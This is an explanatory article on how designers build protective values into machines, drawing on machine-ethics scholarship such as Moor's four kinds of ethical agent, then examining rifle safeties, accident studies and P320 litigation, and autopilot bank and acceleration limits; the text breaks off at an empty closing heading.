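# Moral values designed into machines, from rifle safeties to autopilot comfort limits

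## The rifle safety, the autopilot and the question they raise

Many machines contain parts or settings that exist only because their designers wanted to protect someone. A rifle safety is a catch, lever or button that blocks the trigger or another part of the firing mechanism to keep the rifle from going off by accident. An autopilot is a control system that steers an aircraft along a course the pilot chose. On an airliner, the autopilot's designers also limit how steeply it can bank the plane, which keeps turns gentle for the people in the cabin.

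The rifle safety and the autopilot's bank limit both began with a designer's worry about people. A gunmaker pictured a hunter pushing through a hedge with a branch pressing the trigger, and added a metal catch to block it. An engineer pictured passengers holding hot coffee, and wrote a maximum bank angle into the control program. Neither the catch nor the number contains anything that represents the hunter or the passengers. The catch blocks the trigger whether the muzzle points at a paper target or a friend, and an airliner on a delivery flight with nobody in the cabin turns as gently as a full one.

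A built-in limit is a part, setting or line of code that keeps a machine from doing something its designers wanted to prevent. The rifle safety and the autopilot's bank limit are examples, and philosophers have discussed similar ones. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, considered a breathalyser placed between a car's key and its ignition. An engineer has decided in advance that nobody above a certain blood alcohol level should start the car, and the device applies that decision to every driver. Allen called such a system ethically blind. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers the lift as another example. Philosophers have long debated the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Nobody has to settle that debate for lifts, because their builders enclosed them in vertical shafts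 with no side track.

Philosophers are interested in devices this simple partly because of what engineers might build next. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe machine ethics as an emerging field that tries to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. Explaining what such a machine would add requires explaining what a safety catch already does.

### Three claims about such devices

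Discussions of built-in limits tend to conflate three claims: that the device has a moral value built into it, that this value makes the device trustworthy, and that the device is still not moral. Each claim needs its own argument, and a reasonable person can accept one while rejecting another.

If a rifle safety carries a moral value, concern for life belongs in some way to the catch itself as well as to the gunmaker. The general view that devices can carry values is called the embedded values approach, and Brey sets it out for computers in *Values in technology and disclosive computer ethics*. On this approach, a computer system tends to promote or demote particular values, such as privacy, and people can study those tendencies without looking at any one way of using the system. The rifle safety seems to fit this pattern, since it tends to prevent accidental shots whoever owns the rifle.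 Opponents defend value neutrality, the view that devices have no moral values and only the people who make and use them do.

Both positions can accept a remark by Wendell Wallach, a scholar of bioethics at Yale and Allen's frequent co-author. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, he writes that the values people program into robots and software are largely those of the engineers and designers, or of the companies that employ them. A believer in embedded values can read this as an account of where the machine's values came from, while a defender of neutrality can read it as a reminder that the values still belong to people. Allen and colleagues observe that until recently designers did not consider the values they were implicitly embedding in their products, and they credit ethicists with making engineers more aware of this. The bank limit is an easier case, because somebody knowingly set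 it for the passengers' sake.

Trusting a machine requires separate evidence that its designers meant well and that it works reliably, because a well-intended part can be badly made and a reliable part can serve a bad purpose. A passenger who knows that engineers limited the bank angle for people like her has evidence of their good intentions, but not of the aircraft's reliability. Allen and colleagues argue that to trust machines that have many purposes and operate away from their designers, people must also be confident that the machines' behaviour satisfies appropriate norms, which takes more than traditional product safety. They were writing about robots. A rifle safety may not need anything beyond product safety, in which case calling it trustworthy may mean only that it is well made.

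Almost everyone accepts that the rifle safety is not moral, but people can mean different things by this. They may mean that the catch understands nothing, that it does not act for reasons, or that nobody could sensibly blame it. Allen and colleagues illustrate the point about blame with a toaster that catches fire. The toaster is not at fault, though its designers might be, and an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be just as blameless. They add that in complex machines this blamelessness gives too little protection to the people who might get hurt. So even if everyone agrees that a hospital robot is not moral, its safety still needs discussion.

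A wheelchair ramp makes it seem less odd that a device could carry a moral value without being moral itself. Its builders made it so that people in wheelchairs could get through the door, and it serves that purpose every day, but nobody thinks the ramp is considerate. Someone who believes that values exist only in people would say the value belongs to the builders, and would probably say that any trust in the ramp is trust in them too.

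### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, devised the field's best-known classification of machines by their relation to ethics. His 2009 essay, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes ethical-impact agents, implicit ethical agents, explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents. He used "agent" even more loosely than "robot", which he applied to software as well as hardware.

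An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because their use reduces the exploitation of children as riders. The consequences can also change from good to bad without any change in the machine. Moor imagined a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of each year. It worked correctly and did some good until 2000, then did harm because it treated new dates as earlier than old ones.

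An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to avoid bad outcomes, usually for safety or security, without representing any ethical principle. Moor gives the example of cockpit devices that warn pilots when the ground is near or another aircraft is on a collision path. Another example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the account holds enough money, and often limits daily withdrawals. Moor calls these responses designed reflexes, and says that such machines have a kind of built-in virtue that comes from their hardware or programming, rather than from habit as in a person.

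The rifle safety and the autopilot both fit the category of implicit ethical agents. Neither appears in the 2009 essay, but a machine-written abstract of Moor's earlier paper, *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), lists autopilots and cash machines as implicit ethical agents. Calling a steel catch an "agent" is awkward, but hardly more so than calling a wristwatch one. It is less clear how to classify the whole rifle, which is a weapon with a protective part inside it. Moor allows that one machine can be more than one type of agent, and that some agents are ethical at one time and unethical at another.

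Machines can also have bad values built into them. Moor's example of an implicit unethical agent is the spam zombie, a computer that a virus has configured to send junk email to large numbers of people. A spam zombie may do this as dependably as a cash machine enforces its withdrawal limit, and neither machine understands what it is doing. They differ in what the people behind them were trying to bring about. The sophistication of the mechanism therefore cannot be what makes an implicit agent ethical, and dependability alone is not enough reason to trust a machine.

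Wallach later blurred this category in a talk at the Carnegie Council. He described implicit agents as those that have an ethical impact even though ethics was not necessarily their concern, and gave the camel jockeys as Moor's classic example. Moor's 2009 essay puts the jockeys in a different category, so Wallach's account merges two of Moor's kinds. The distinction matters for the rifle safety because the catch's only job is to protect people, whereas a robot jockey benefits children by taking their place on the camel and needs no component designed for their sake.

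The other slip is about cockpit warning systems. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, a recent reassessment of Moor's scheme, describes them as enforcing safe flight paths regardless of what the pilot decides, but Moor says only that they alert the pilot. Although alarms and rifle safeties both count as implicit ethical agents, an alarm leaves the decision with a human being, while a rifle safety blocks the trigger until somebody moves the catch.

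*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* also argues that most current AI applications, including self-driving vehicles and content filters, fit the implicit category better than the explicit one, because hard-coded safety constraints keep their behaviour acceptable. It finds that the scheme works less well for generative systems, whose outputs can go beyond the boundaries their designers set.

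An explicit ethical agent is a machine that identifies ethical information and uses it to decide what to do. When principles conflict, it can work out a reasonable resolution. In Moor's phrase, it would act from ethics, not merely according to ethics. He took his examples from fiction. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories consult three laws before they act, and Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, cannot kill a human being even under orders. In 2009 Moor still considered sophisticated machines like these futuristic, but he wanted researchers to aim for them and thought implicit ethical agents alone were too modest a goal.

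Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements across many situations, and can often justify them. They differ from other ethical agents in having features that people normally attribute to one another, such as consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor did not expect robots to reach this level in the foreseeable future, if ever, and argued that robot ethics could make progress without settling the matter.

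### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) approaches the same subject using two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. According to a profile of Wallach in Yale Scientific, autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity depends on which inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has enough autonomy to turn on a furnace or a fan.

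Allen says in *The Future of Moral Machines* that he means autonomy in the engineer's sense, not the philosopher's. A self-driving car may pick its own route across town, but it will not decide to leave its owner and pursue other goals. The thermostat's sensitivity is ethical only in a limited sense. A cold room can matter a great deal to a frail person, but the thermostat registers only the temperature.

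As machines gain on both scales, they pass through three stages. One is operational morality, in which designers and programmers have largely settled in advance what counts as acceptable behaviour. Allen explains in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that this generally suits machines with few options in fairly closed environments, because their designers may be able to foresee the situations and specify the preferred action for each. Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can foresee that a patient will one day refuse medication, and they can program a response. Wallach holds that the moral significance of that response lies entirely with the humans who design and use the robot, which a defender of value neutrality could say of every machine.

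Whether a rifle safety reaches even the stage of operational morality depends on how the term is used. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, which traces the term to work by Wallach in 2003, presents operational morality as growing out of engineers' ordinary concern for safe and reliable tools. But it associates the stage with intelligent machines that are sensitive to moral considerations and can choose among courses of action. A rifle safety is a steel catch that cannot choose, so it does not qualify under this usage. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen granted a kind of operational morality to the ignition breathalyser, although he called it dumb and inflexible. By that standard the rifle safety also qualifies, and this looser usage has the advantage of including simple devices.

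A machine has functional morality when it has some ability to assess moral considerations itself. Allen says that in more open environments, a machine must detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and choose among its options accordingly. *Moral Machines*, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes moral agents as regulating their behaviour in light of the harms they may cause or the duties they may neglect. In this literature, an artificial moral agent is a machine built to take such considerations into account when it chooses an action. Full moral agency, the kind human beings have, goes beyond functional morality. Allen leaves open whether there are any limits to what machines can do.

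Functional morality resembles Moor's explicit agency, but Moor describes explicit agents as having general principles or rules that they adjust to fit the situation. In an online discussion of Allen's essay, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy questioned the need for such principles. He argued that people want a machine to pick the most appropriate option in a complex and novel situation, and that insisting it follow moral principles adds an optional piece of theory. Allen largely agreed, suggesting that ethical theories may serve mainly to evaluate actions afterwards rather than as active reasons at the moment of decision. If that is right, a machine could score well on ethical sensitivity without containing anything like a moral rule.

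Yale Scientific supplies the positions of the hammer and the thermostat on the two scales. The other entries below follow from the definitions.

| Device | Autonomy | Sensitivity | Moor's kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer | None | None | Ethical-impact agent at most |
| Rifle safety, worked by hand | None; it stays where the shooter puts it | None | Implicit ethical agent |
| Thermostat | Turns a furnace or fan on | Temperature | Ethical-impact agent, or implicit if its makers added a limit to protect people |
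| Airliner autopilot | Steers along a course the pilot has selected | Speed, height, angle of bank and the like | Implicit ethical agent |

Wallach and Allen's scheme puts the hammer and the rifle safety at the same point, but Moor's puts them in different categories. Wallach and Allen's axes measure what a machine can do and detect, and by that measure a safety catch is as inert as a hammer. Moor's implicit category depends on why the designers made the machine as they did. His scheme is therefore more useful for asking whether the catch carries a value, while the axes are better suited to asking how a machine will handle unexpected events.

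The autopilot is high on the autonomy axis and low on the other. It measures bank angle continuously but does not detect discomfort. Engineers linked the two before the aircraft flew, and the program contains only the resulting limit. Allen and colleagues say much the same of the driverless trains of 2006, which they call ethically oblivious. This need not be a defect. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Wallach and Allen's stress on autonomy for drawing attention away from other ways of making powerful machines safe, such as keeping them apart from people or leaving a human in control. An airliner's pilot can take over when a sharper turn is needed.

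Allen says that he and Wallach did not intend hard and fast distinctions between the stages, and Yale Scientific reports that Wallach sees moral agency as a continuum from everyday objects to robots with full moral agency. An autopilot that relaxed its bank limit whenever the cabin was empty would be slightly further along the sensitivity axis, though it would still be following its designers' instructions. There is no agreed point at which such small moves add up to functional morality.

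## How a rifle safety works and whom it protects

A rifle fires when a steel rod, the firing pin, strikes the primer, a small charge in the base of the cartridge that ignites the powder. In a typical bolt-action hunting rifle, working the bolt compresses a strong spring behind the pin. A catch called the sear holds the pin back, and the trigger keeps the sear in place. When the shooter presses the trigger, the sear moves out of the way and the spring drives the pin forward. Some guns have a hammer that hits the pin, and many pistols have a spring-driven pin called a striker, but the sequence is much the same.

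A manual safety, which the shooter moves by hand, can interrupt this sequence at the trigger, the sear or the firing pin. The simplest kind locks the trigger, which keeps the branch in the hedge from firing the rifle, because a branch can only push on the trigger. It doesn't secure the sear, which may be holding back a heavy spring by a very narrow edge. If that edge wears down or a hard knock shakes it loose, the pin goes forward even though the trigger never moved. A safety that locks the sear prevents most of those accidents too, as long as the sear and the notch it rests against stay intact. A safety that blocks the firing pin's path still works after a failure further back, such as a pressed trigger, a worn sear or a fall onto rocks.

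### Devices that need no action from the user

A manual safety protects nobody while it is off, so designers have added devices that work without anyone remembering them. A drop safety is usually a block that sits in front of the firing pin or hammer until a pull on the trigger moves it aside. If the gun falls, the trigger normally stays still, so the block stays in place. A grip safety is a lever in the handle that prevents the gun from firing unless the shooter's palm squeezes it while holding the gun. On many pistols, a small tab in the face of the trigger keeps the trigger from moving until something presses the tab.

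Other devices guard against a user's mistaken belief that the gun is unloaded, or against use by the wrong person. A loaded-chamber indicator is a small pin or lever that sticks up when a cartridge is in the chamber, the space from which the gun fires. A magazine disconnect stops the gun from firing after someone removes the magazine, the box that holds the ammunition. A child-proof safety is a trigger lock that a small child lacks the strength or understanding to undo. A user-recognition lock lets only an approved person fire the gun, identifying them by a fingerprint or a radio tag in a ring, for example.

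| Device | Mistake the designer had in mind | Whose mistake | Who is spared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual safety | Something presses the trigger too early | The shooter's | The shooter or a companion |
| Drop safety | The gun falls or takes a knock | That of whoever is handling it | Anyone the muzzle happens to point at |
| Grip safety or trigger tab | A strap, twig or zip catches the trigger | The carrier's | Mostly the carrier |
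| Loaded-chamber indicator | Someone thinks the gun is empty | The shooter's, often a teenager | The shooter, or a friend or relative |
| Magazine disconnect | Someone removes the magazine and forgets the cartridge in the chamber | The shooter's | The same people |
| Child-proof safety | Someone leaves a loaded gun within reach | Usually a parent's | The child and any playmates |
| User-recognition lock | The gun gets into the wrong hands | The owner's | Children, and an owner whose gun is snatched |

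A mistake with a gun often hurts someone other than the person who made it. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* reports that, in US records for 2023, about half of the people who died in unintentional shootings had shot themselves and about a third had been shot by someone else.

Almost none of these devices protects a person whom someone deliberately aims at. When the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, published *Accidental Shootings* (1991), accidents made up only 5 per cent of US firearm deaths, suicides 56 per cent and homicides most of the rest. The devices also cannot prevent some accidents, because the shooter means to fire. In one of GAO's cases, a friend mistook an 18-year-old for a deer, and would have taken any safety off before shooting. User-recognition locks are a partial exception, since they can stop a thief, or a teenager who has found a parent's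 gun, from firing it even on purpose. Magazine disconnects have occasionally helped too, when police officers who were losing a struggle for their pistols ejected the magazine so that the attacker could not fire.

### Readiness against accident prevention

People who carry guns for defence want them to fire at once, but a safety that prevents an accidental shot can also prevent or delay an intended one. Fumbling with the safety may let a hunter's deer escape or get a police officer killed.

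Designers settle much of this conflict by choosing the gun's default state. An ordinary manual safety stays where the user left it, so the default depends on the user's habits. Some double-barrelled shotguns put the safety back on every time the shooter opens them to reload, which favours preventing accidents. A grip safety prevents firing unless the shooter's hand is closed around the grip, so it adds very little delay. Many revolvers have no manual safety to switch off. Their makers rely on a long, heavy trigger pull, which is hard to complete by accident.

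The magazine disconnect, which stops a pistol from firing when the magazine is out, is harder to settle this way. Supporters say it prevents accidents when an owner removes the magazine and believes the gun is empty. Critics worry about an officer who knocks the magazine loose in a gunfight and can't fire the cartridge still in the chamber. A 2003 California law required the device on new semi-automatic pistol designs from 2007, while the gunmaker Ruger has advertised the lack of one as an advantage of a backup pistol for police. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on whether the gun is kept in a bedside drawer or a police holster, which the manufacturer often does not know.

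### How many deaths the devices might prevent

GAO's study remains the best-known attempt to count the deaths that child-proof safeties and loading indicators could prevent. GAO staff picked 110 US counties and independent cities at random, looked for accidental firearm deaths there from 1988 and 1989, and reviewed 107 case files. They counted a death as preventable by a child-proof safety if the shooter was under six, because experts advised that the device would not reliably stop older children. They counted it as preventable by a loading indicator if the file showed that the shooter believed the gun was empty.

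By those rules, a child-proof safety could have prevented 9 of the deaths (8 per cent) and an indicator another 25 (23 per cent). Neither would have prevented 52, and the files on the other 21 had too little information to judge. Projected to the whole country, the preventable deaths came to about 458 of the 1,501 accidental shooting deaths in 1988, give or take 89.

GAO describes a 15-year-old who took a pistol from his father's nightstand, removed the magazine and playfully pointed the gun at his 11-year-old sister. A cartridge was still in the chamber, and the gun fired and killed her. A loaded-chamber indicator might have warned him. A magazine disconnect would have stopped the shot whether or not he looked, and so would a user-recognition lock set for his father. GAO studied neither of those two devices, and its age limit also kept the childhood figure low. In GAO testimony on the same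 107 deaths, more than half involved a shooter aged 18 or under.

Vernick and colleagues (2003), in *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths*, studied the devices GAO had left out. They applied similar coding rules to 117 deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee between 1991 and 1998. They judged that a user-recognition lock could have prevented 37 per cent of the deaths, a loaded-chamber indicator 20 per cent and a magazine disconnect 4 per cent, and that at least one of the three could have prevented 44 per cent.

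Both studies estimated what the devices could do under favourable assumptions, and neither compared guns with and without them. GAO assumed that every gun would have the device. Counting a death as preventable by an indicator also assumes that the shooter would have looked at it and understood it, which a teenager showing off to friends may well not do. The figures for locks are more reliable because a lock works without the shooter noticing anything, as long as the owner keeps using it.

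Most of this evidence concerns handguns, which were involved in most of GAO's cases and in 81 per cent of those that Vernick and colleagues studied. In the US data for 2022, *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* attributes 62.5 per cent of unintentional firearm deaths to handguns and 8.3 per cent to rifles, with the type unknown in nearly a quarter. In one of the few rifle cases that GAO described in detail, a hunter jumped into the back of a pickup truck and his rifle knocked against the truck bed and fired, killing a passenger in the cab. GAO classed the death as not preventable only because it was considering just child-proof safeties and indicators. A firing-pin block is meant to stop a rifle from firing when it is knocked in this way.

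Newer studies describe the accidents more fully but do not test the devices. *Unintentional firearm deaths in the United States 2005–2015* reports about 430 deaths a year, far below the 1,501 in 1988. Safer guns may have contributed to the decline, but so may other changes. To explain an earlier decline, GAO listed training, more careful storage and better trauma care, but could not choose among them. *Unintended shootings in a large metropolitan area* covers 216 shootings between 1996 and 2000, six of them fatal. Among the 122 with enough information to classify, mishandling played a part in 74 per cent and deficient gun design in 32 per cent. The categories overlap because a careless act and a missing safety can both contribute to one injury.

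### The Remington 700

A safety can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Owners of the Remington Model 700, a bolt-action hunting rifle on sale since 1962, complained for decades that it fired when they moved the safety to the "fire" position. Their lawyers blamed the connector, a small loose part between the trigger and the sear. They argued that dirt or old lubricant could keep the connector from returning to its place under the sear. While the safety was on, it held the sear up. When the owner took it off, the sear dropped because nothing was beneath it, and the rifle fired with nobody touching the trigger.

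On older rifles the safety also locked the bolt, so the owner had to release the safety to unload. In 2000 Barbara Barber was unloading a Model 700 in Montana when it fired as she released the safety. The bullet passed through a horse trailer and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus.

Remington denied that the design was defective. It pointed to the millions of rifles in use, including by the police and the military, and blamed accidents on poor maintenance, altered triggers and careless handling. In a class action, *Pollard v. Remington*, it agreed to replace triggers for free without admitting a defect, and a federal court approved the settlement in 2017. So no court decided whether the design was defective across the whole line of rifles. If the owners were right, a block on the firing pin would have kept the rifle from firing when the sear fell.

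### The SIG P320

The current dispute is about the SIG Sauer P320, a pistol that in most versions has no external safety. *Colwell v. Sig Sauer, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the design of one such version. The sear holds back a cocked striker, and a separate lock blocks the striker if the sear slips. James Tertin, a gunsmith testifying for the injured officer, measured the overlap between sear and striker at 0.04 inches, about a millimetre. He also found that moving the trigger less than a tenth of an inch, with 1.5 pounds of pressure, disengaged the lock. SIG's expert put a full trigger pull at about 6.4 pounds and considered the pistol safe without an external safety.

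Many claimants say that their pistols fired without anyone pulling the trigger. This can mean that the pistol fired while the trigger was still, or that an object such as a zip moved the trigger too easily. In Colwell's case, both sides agreed that the trigger must move for the pistol to fire. SIG usually replies that the gun cannot fire without a trigger pull, which addresses only the first claim. The second complaint is that the pistol has no mechanism to distinguish a finger from a zip, and a trigger tab would at least reduce the area that a stray object has to hit.

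Michael Colwell, a police sergeant in Troy, New York, was shot in the leg by his own pistol during training in 2021. He said the pistol was in its holster and his hand was elsewhere, but according to some accident reports he was still holstering it. SIG sold a model with a thumb safety, but Colwell's department had not bought it. Tertin admitted he did not know whether Colwell would have switched a thumb safety on. A tab safety would not have needed switching on.

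The Second Circuit agreed that the experts could not say what had caused this accident, but it let a jury decide. One judge dissented, arguing that jurors "could do little more than guess" (Stempel, Reuters). In November 2026 the jury found for Colwell. According to AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026), Sig Sauer plans to appeal and says there was no credible evidence that anything but Colwell's finger pulled the trigger.

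Other juries have reached conflicting verdicts. Vermont Public's *Jury finds Sig Sauer liable for pistol shooting; awards $2.3M in damages* (2024) reports the first verdict against the company, in Georgia. A Philadelphia jury later awarded $11 million. A judge struck out $10 million of that but let the finding of a defect stand, as Security Management's *Pennsylvania Judge Vacates $10 Million Penalty Against SIG SAUER* explains. In August 2026 a jury in Maine found no defect in the pistol that had wounded a sheriff's deputy, David Cole. The company said Cole's jacket zip had caught between the trigger and a holster that SIG did not make, as Andrews (2026) reports in *Jury sides with Sig Sauer in lawsuit by Maine detective*.

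SIG has also won in a federal appeals court, which unanimously ordered the dismissal of a class action, according to Sig Sauer's *Federal Court of Appeals Orders Dismissal of P320 Class Action Lawsuit* (2026). The company counts 26 dismissals or defence verdicts, and cites a US military inspection of 113,479 pistols that found the M17 and M18 safe. Those are military versions of the P320 with a thumb safety, so the inspection is weaker evidence about pistols sold without one. New Jersey is suing for a recall, and Legal Newsline's *New Jersey on verge of favorable ruling in Sig Sauer P320 recall* reports hundreds of private claims.

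Sig Sauer has also argued that it left out the safety to keep the pistol ready to fire. Curley (2026), in *Sig Sauer's 'Feature' Argument Can't Nix Gun Defect Suit*, reports that a federal judge in Maine called this argument "bravado" and sent a detective's claim to trial. The argument has some merit, because some police forces do want a pistol with no safety to switch off, though the judge's impatience is understandable. It is a stronger argument against a thumb safety than against a trigger tab, which requires no extra movement from the shooter.

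### Whether a safety makes people careless

Gun instructors teach people to keep the muzzle pointed somewhere harmless even when the safety is on, because any mechanism can fail. Some worry that a safety undermines this habit. The Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute, a US trade body, raises a similar objection to magazine disconnects, arguing that owners may start judging whether a gun is safe by whether the magazine is in, when they should open the action and look.

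There is little evidence that safeties make people careless, though the worry is plausible. GAO found clear breaches of good gun handling in 90 of its 107 cases, which shows that carelessness is common but not that safeties cause it. Testing the idea would require comparing how people handle guns with and without a given device, which the accident studies did not do.

Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles are a rough parallel. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the caps had made parents less careful. His evidence was that aspirin poisonings had not clearly fallen and poisonings from other painkillers had risen. Gregory Rodgers later found that the caps had substantially reduced child deaths from prescription drugs. The caps could therefore do more good than harm even if some parents became less careful.

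Guns may differ, because a single lapse is more likely to kill. Wilson, Mintz and colleagues (2023), in *Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years*, found that the guns in these deaths had often been stored loaded and unlocked, and that children commonly got them from nightstands and other sleeping areas. A parent who trusts the safety catch may feel more comfortable keeping a loaded pistol there, but a child can push an ordinary catch off.

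## How an autopilot limits manoeuvres for comfort

For comfort, designers limit how far an autopilot will bank the aircraft, how quickly it will roll into the bank, and how sharply it will level off at a new height. These limits are numbers that apply the whole time the autopilot is flying. Lower limits give a smoother ride, but the aircraft needs more room and time for the same manoeuvre.

### One turn, step by step

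An aircraft turns by banking, or tilting its wings. Lift acts at right angles to the wings, so when they tilt, part of the lift pulls the aircraft sideways and curves its path. To turn the aircraft on autopilot, the pilot uses a knob to select a new heading, the compass direction in which the nose should point.

*Aircraft Lateral Autopilots* (2004), a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes an autopilot that uses a feedback loop to turn an aircraft to a selected heading. The autopilot subtracts the present heading from the selected one, then multiplies the difference by a constant to get a desired bank angle. A second stage compares the desired bank with the actual bank, which a gyroscope measures, and moves the ailerons, the hinged panels on the wings that roll the aircraft. This stage also reduces the aileron movement in proportion to the roll rate, so that the aircraft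 does not overshoot the desired bank. As the aircraft nears the selected heading, the desired bank shrinks until the wings are level.

The constant in the notes is V/(τg), where V is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and τ is a time the designer chooses, usually 15 to 20 seconds. A smaller τ makes the autopilot correct its heading faster. For an aircraft flying at 250 knots (129 m/s) with τ set to 20 seconds, each degree of heading error produces about two-thirds of a degree of desired bank. A 90-degree turn would therefore begin with a command for 59 degrees of bank, and the passengers would feel almost twice their normal weight.

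The comfort limit sits between the two stages. The limiter passes on the desired bank unchanged unless it exceeds the maximum, in which case it substitutes the maximum. The notes recommend a limiter because "very large bank angles" can result without one, and their simulation code applies a 30-degree limit in a single line. With a 25-degree limit, the aircraft in the example would bank to 25 degrees instead of 59, stay there until the heading error had fallen to about 38 degrees, and then gradually level its wings. It would still reach the selected heading, but would take longer.

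The limiter restricts only the autopilot's commands, so a gust or another aircraft's wake can still roll the plane to 40 degrees, whatever the limit is. The autopilot will then try to roll it back. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends alerting the pilots when an aircraft exceeds its autopilot's limits on bank or pitch (the angle of the nose above or below the horizon), since they may need to take over.

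Designers often limit the roll rate as well. *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a US Army aircraft manual, lists a maximum of 25 degrees of bank and 3.5 degrees of roll per second for turns to a selected heading, so the aircraft takes about seven seconds to reach the maximum bank. If the pilot steers with the autopilot's turn knob instead, the limits rise to 30 degrees and 15 degrees per second. The manual does not explain the difference, but a pilot turning the knob can judge how quickly to roll.

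### What gentle turns cost in room

In a level turn, the upward part of the lift must still support the aircraft's weight. If L is the lift, W the weight and φ the bank angle, then L cos φ = W. The load factor n is the lift divided by the weight, so

n = 1/cos φ.

Passengers feel the load factor as a change in their own weight. At 1.10 g, a person feels 10 per cent heavier than usual. The sideways part of the lift, L sin φ, keeps the aircraft on a circle of radius R, which takes an acceleration of V²/R. Combining the two equations gives tan φ = V²/(gR), or

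R = V²/(g tan φ).

The table gives the results of both formulas for an aircraft flying at 250 knots through the surrounding air. The times exclude rolling into and out of the turn.

| Bank angle | Load factor | Apparent weight of a 70 kg passenger | Radius | Time to reverse course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 1.04 g | 72 kg | 6.3 km | 154 seconds |
| 25° | 1.10 g | 77 kg | 3.6 km | 88 seconds |
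| 45° | 1.41 g | 99 kg | 1.7 km | 41 seconds |
| 60° | 2.00 g | 140 kg | 1.0 km | 24 seconds |

An aircraft reversing course needs a space about 7.2 km wide at 25 degrees of bank, but only 3.4 km at 45 degrees. The difference rarely matters in open sky, but in a mountain valley it could determine whether the aircraft has room to turn around and get out.

In a steady level turn, the load factor depends only on the bank angle, so a 25-degree limit holds the load to 1.10 g at any speed. This makes bank angle a convenient quantity to limit. However, the radius of the turn grows with the square of the speed, and at 450 knots a 25-degree bank gives a radius of nearly 12 km.

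Limiting bank helps prevent stalls as well as keeping passengers comfortable. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the speed at which this happens rises with the square root of the load factor. It is about 5 per cent higher at 25 degrees of bank than in straight flight, and 19 per cent higher at 45 degrees. Engineers would therefore want a bank limit even if comfort didn't matter, and nobody could tell from the number alone which concern had produced it. The circular is better evidence of the motive, because in it the FAA recommends that an autopilot turn to a selected heading promptly but in a way "consistent with occupant comfort".

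### Half-bank and soft-ride modes

Some autopilots have a half-bank mode, which lowers the bank limit further. On CRJ regional jets, it limits the commanded bank to 15 degrees, according to Bombardier's *Automatic Flight Control System* (2003), a chapter of the crew manual. Pilots can select it with a button, and it comes on automatically when the aircraft climbs through 31,600 feet.

The automatic switch to half-bank turns at a fixed height suggests that the mode is meant to preserve a safety margin, though the turns also feel gentler. In thin air, a jet has less margin between its flying speed and the speeds at which disturbed airflow starts to shake the wings, and a steep bank reduces it further. Bombardier's chapter gives no reason for the mode. The FAA mentions this margin as a high-altitude safety problem that can arise when a navigation computer's steering commands conflict with the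 autopilot's bank limits.

Reducing the bank from 25 degrees to 15 makes the turn radius about 74 per cent larger at any given speed. This can be a problem in a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop that aircraft fly while waiting to land, because controllers keep only a certain area clear around it. SpiceWeasel, in *CRJ-200*, a thread on a pilots' forum, wrote that crews at their airline were supposed to switch half-bank off when holding above 31,600 feet, to stay inside the protected area. An anonymous post is weak evidence about airline procedure, but the geometry supports it.

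Other modes make the autopilot less forceful in rough air. *TM 1-1510-218-10*, the manual for several versions of the US Army's C-12, a small twin-propeller transport, describes a "soft ride" button that lowers the autopilot's gains while keeping the aircraft stable. A gain is the amount of correction the autopilot applies for each unit of error. With lower gains, the autopilot lets the aircraft wander a little instead of moving the controls sharply at every bump.

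The CRJ has a turbulence mode, which the autopilot cancels when it picks up the localizer, the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Close to the ground, drifting off course is more dangerous than a rough ride.

### Levelling off and climbing away

Autopilots limit vertical manoeuvres on the same principle. When a climbing aircraft nears its selected height, the autopilot must lower the nose to level off. *TM 1-1510-218-10* sets a maximum of 0.2 g for this manoeuvre, so passengers feel at most a fifth lighter at the end of a climb, or a fifth heavier at the end of a descent.

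The height needed to level off is v²/(2a), where v is the vertical speed and a is the acceleration the limit allows. The C-12's autopilot can level off from a climb of up to 4,000 feet per minute (about 20 m/s). At 0.2 g, levelling off from that speed takes about 105 metres (345 feet) of height. Halving the limit to 0.1 g would make the ride smoother but double the height needed.

If the autopilot starts levelling off too late, its acceleration limit can make it overshoot the selected height, and another aircraft may be flying only 1,000 feet above. The FAA's guideline for this case is that an autopilot should normally level off with "consideration for occupant comfort", but designers may raise the acceleration limit as far as occupant safety allows to reduce an overshoot.

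Safety also comes before comfort in a go-around, when the pilots abandon a landing and climb away. At full power the nose can rise steeply. The FAA accepts a design that reduces thrust to lower the nose for comfort, but only after the aircraft has established a safe climb. The pilot should still be able to return to full thrust.

### Jerk and research on ride comfort

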